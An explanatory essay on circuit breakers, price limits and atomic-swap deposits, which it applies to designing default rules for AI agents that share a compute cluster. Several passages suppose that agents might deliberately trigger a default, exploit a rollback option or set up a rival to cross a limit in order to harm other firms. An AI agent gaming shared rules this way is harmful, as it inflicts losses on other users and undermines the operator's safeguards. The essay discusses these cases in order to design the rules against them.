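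Suppose optimists value a share at 100 and pessimists value it at 90. If optimists own 90% of the wealth, the ordinary price is 99, and it drops by 9 at the halt. If each group owns half, the ordinary price is 95, and it drops by 5. Surprisingly, a breaker amplifies price swings more when pessimists are scarce.

The model also implies that records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it takes effect, because traders weren't yet reacting to it. BOFIT's figure of 20 suspensions may therefore be too low. A deployer that sets a threshold using logs from before the threshold existed could likewise underestimate how often its agents will trigger the default.

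A milder default can also encourage a rush to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, study investors who sell early in case a later shock forces everyone to sell at once. Selling early is wasteful if no shock comes. A tight breaker can prevent some of this waste when a later shock is fairly likely. But when a shock is unlikely, a breaker that is too tight limits what early sellers can lose, so more investors sell early. Milder defaults encouraged tougher demands in bargaining for a similar reason.

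### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

Hui Chen and colleagues tested their model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Bad news could explain part of this pattern, since it both pushes the market towards the threshold and unsettles traders.

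Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed more than 30 million observations from the four Chinese halts. They found a magnet effect even after allowing for the tendency of falling prices to keep falling, and it was larger for the threshold that closed the market for the day than for the one that paused it for 15 minutes. That fits the model, in which traders fear being unable to sell. However, *DO CIRCUIT BREAKERS IMPEDE TRADING BEHAVIOR?* also used prices from within the trading day and found no magnet effect between the two Chinese thresholds. This disagreement isn't surprising, since there were only two days to study.

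The American exchanges had four halts to examine from March 2020, early in the pandemic. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% without reaching the first threshold, 7%. On 16 March it passed 7% and fell as far as 12.18%, short of the second threshold, 13%. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence does not support a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It drew no conclusion about 20%, which the market has never reached under the current rule. But the group was judging the exchanges' own rule on only a few days of trading, and a market that stops short of a threshold may still have fallen faster as it approached. Xiang and Lu's results also suggest that the effect would be strongest at 20%, the threshold that closes the market for the day.

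Whether a halt calms people may depend on what they learn during it. In the laboratory experiment in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, Magnani and Munro (2020) found that circuit breakers could have perverse effects on trading when participants had poor information. When the information was good, breakers could help by giving participants time to learn the true state of affairs. A deployer that pauses its agents should probably use the pause to inform them, for example about how much capacity is left.

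Some investors appear to trigger a market rule deliberately. Most Chinese shares can't rise or fall by more than 10% in a day. In *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) examined accounts on the Shenzhen exchange and found that the largest individual investors bought heavily on days when a share hit its upper limit and sold the next day. As a group, they bought 0.69% of the company's tradable shares, then sold 0.51%. Because the limit had stopped the price from rising further, the price tended to open higher the next morning, and smaller investors bought. In the long run, the price fell back.

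The exchange also applies a tighter limit of 5% to struggling companies. After 119 companies moved to it, daily rises of more than 4% became more common. The data cover groups of investors and can't show what any one of them intended, but they suggest that the rule created the profit these investors were seeking. The same investors did not try this at the limit on price falls, probably because betting on a falling price is hard in China.

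### The free option in an atomic swap

An atomic swap lets two people exchange coins on different blockchains (shared public ledgers) without trusting each other or a third party. If they don't complete the exchange in time, both get their coins back. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to exchange coins worth $100.

1. Alice chooses a secret number and publishes its *hash*, a fingerprint that doesn't reveal the number. She locks her coins in a contract that lets Bob collect them with the secret within 48 hours. After that, they return to her.
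2. Bob locks his coins under the same hash. Alice can collect them with the secret within 24 hours, after which they return to him.
3. Alice collects Bob's coins, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob uses the secret to collect Alice's coins.

With a refund as the default, neither Alice nor Bob can lose coins to the other. But once Bob has locked his coins, only Alice can complete the exchange, and she has a day to decide. *Open problems in cross-chain protocols* (2021) points out that the rate is now fixed, so she can watch prices elsewhere and then complete the exchange or let the refund happen, whichever suits her.

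Suppose that by the end of the day Bob's coins are equally likely to be worth $110 or $90, while Alice's are still worth $100. If Alice had to complete the swap, she would break even on average. Instead, she completes it if Bob's coins are worth $110 and takes the refund if they are worth $90. She gains $5 on average, and Bob loses $5 on average compared with never having offered to swap. Alice has an option to buy Bob's coins at a fixed price. Options normally cost money, but she pays no premium for this one, as Mazumdar (2022) observes in *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps*.

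Bob can also withdraw, by declining to lock his coins after Alice has locked hers. Her coins are then stuck until the deadline, and she pays fees to lock and recover them. *Hedging Against Sore Loser Attacks in Cross-Chain Transactions* (Xue and Herlihy, 2021) uses the term "sore loser" attack for cases where one party stops partway and leaves the others' assets locked up. Someone who wanted only to harm a rival could do the same.

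The usual remedy is a deposit that Alice forfeits to Bob if she withdraws. She then withdraws only if the value of his coins has fallen by more than the deposit.

| Alice's deposit | What she does if Bob's coins fall to $90 | Her average gain, and Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the refund | $5 |
| $2 | Takes the refund and forfeits $2 | $4 |
| $6 | Takes the refund and forfeits $6 | $2 |
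| More than $10 | Completes the swap | $0 |

*Failure is (literally) an Option* (2021) suggests that a premium of 2% is often appropriate. In this example, 2% would remove only a fifth of Alice's advantage, though it would be enough for coins whose prices hardly moved in a day. The deposit also creates a problem, because the parties have to lock it before the swap and either might stop at that stage. Xue and Herlihy show that their protocols can make the remaining exposure as small as the parties like but can't remove it.

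*Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) reviews two other remedies. Alice could pay Bob for the option in advance, as she would in an ordinary options market. A fee of $5 would compensate him fairly, but it would not make her any less likely to withdraw, because she can't get the fee back by completing the swap. Or they could split the exchange into many tiny swaps, so that neither ever has much at stake, but this requires more transactions. Shorter deadlines also help, since prices have less time to move. But *Atomic Swaptions* (2018) notes that the parties still need enough time to carry out the steps, and honest traders with slow connections will miss a deadline that is too short.

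Any deployer that uses a rollback as the default can create the same kind of option. If the agents commit one after another and conditions change in the meantime, the last agent to confirm can decide whether the deal still suits it, while the others have to wait.

### Making the default harder to abuse

A *graduated default* limits the damage an agent can do with one violation. Suppose the cluster's owner responds to the first unapproved request by giving each firm a quarter of the machines, which is enough for most of firm 2's urgent work. Firm 2's loss might fall from 6 units to 1, and firm 1's from 1 to 0.5. Firm 1 would then gain only 0.25 from its rival's loss, less than the 0.5 it would lose itself, so triggering the default would no longer be worthwhile.

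Using stages weakens deterrence at the first step and risks a rush towards the next. The Chinese thresholds were two percentage points apart, whereas the American ones are six and seven points apart. A first step that is mild enough to use often may also become routine. South Korea's exchange, which uses stages too, first restricts automated "program" trading, then halts all trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8% and again after 15%, and closes the market at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 28 July 2026 the restrictions on program trading did not stop the index from falling 8%. The exchange halted trading again the next day, for the eighth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

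*Deposits* work on the cluster much as they do in a swap. Each firm would pay the owner before the night and get its money back unless its agent left the approved set. The deposit has to exceed what the agent could gain by triggering the default, which is 0.5 for the firm with a rival and 1 for the firm that wanted its booking fee back. Every firm must tie up money every night, even when nothing goes wrong, and some small firms may not be able to afford it. A false alarm takes money from a firm that followed the rules. As with a group penalty, whoever receives the forfeited deposits gains from a failure. Mazumdar's *Quick Swap* protocol eases the burden on honest traders by letting a party cancel a deal it no longer likes and penalizing only a party that stalls.

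The owner could go further and *charge the agent that triggered the default* for everything the others lost. If firm 1 had to pay firm 2 the full 6 units, firm 2 would be no worse off, so firm 1 would gain nothing from trying to hurt it and would lose 7 units in total. The owner doesn't need to know how much firm 1 wants to hurt its rival, because the charge works regardless. A firm that wanted an idle night for its own sake would cause one only if the night were worth more to it than the others lost.

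But the owner would have to measure those losses, and firm 2 would have reason to exaggerate them. As with a fine, the owner would also have to identify the culprit, which is hard when a market falls 7% because every seller has contributed. Even with clear records, the owner could blame the wrong firm. On the cluster with the cooling limit, firm 1 could start 10 machines first, so that firm 2's usual 5 take the total past 14. A rule that charged whoever crossed the limit would then charge firm 2. But at least that rule wouldn't single out an agent in advance, unlike the rule that eliminated the poorest.

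The last approach is to *limit who can trigger the default*. The American circuit breaker follows an index rather than any one traded product, because a temporary order imbalance in a single product could set off a false halt. A trader would have to move the prices of many large companies to trigger it. South Korea requires the fall to last for more than a minute, so a brief push doesn't trigger a halt. The American rule also allows each of the two shorter halts only once a day, so nobody can keep stopping the market at 7%.

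All these limits leave gaps. On 16 March 2020 the American market reached the first threshold within about a second of opening, so a one-minute test would have let trading continue while prices fell very fast. Later that day the index lost another five percentage points without another market-wide halt.

The gap would be worse on the cluster. If the owner cancelled the night only when both agents asked for everything, neither could cause an idle night alone, but an agent that defected alone would again get the whole cluster, so cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The owner could instead trim a lone oversized request to half the machines, charge the firm that sent it, and cancel the night only if the trimming failed. A firm that wanted an idle night could no longer get one just by asking for too much, although it might try to make the trimming fail.
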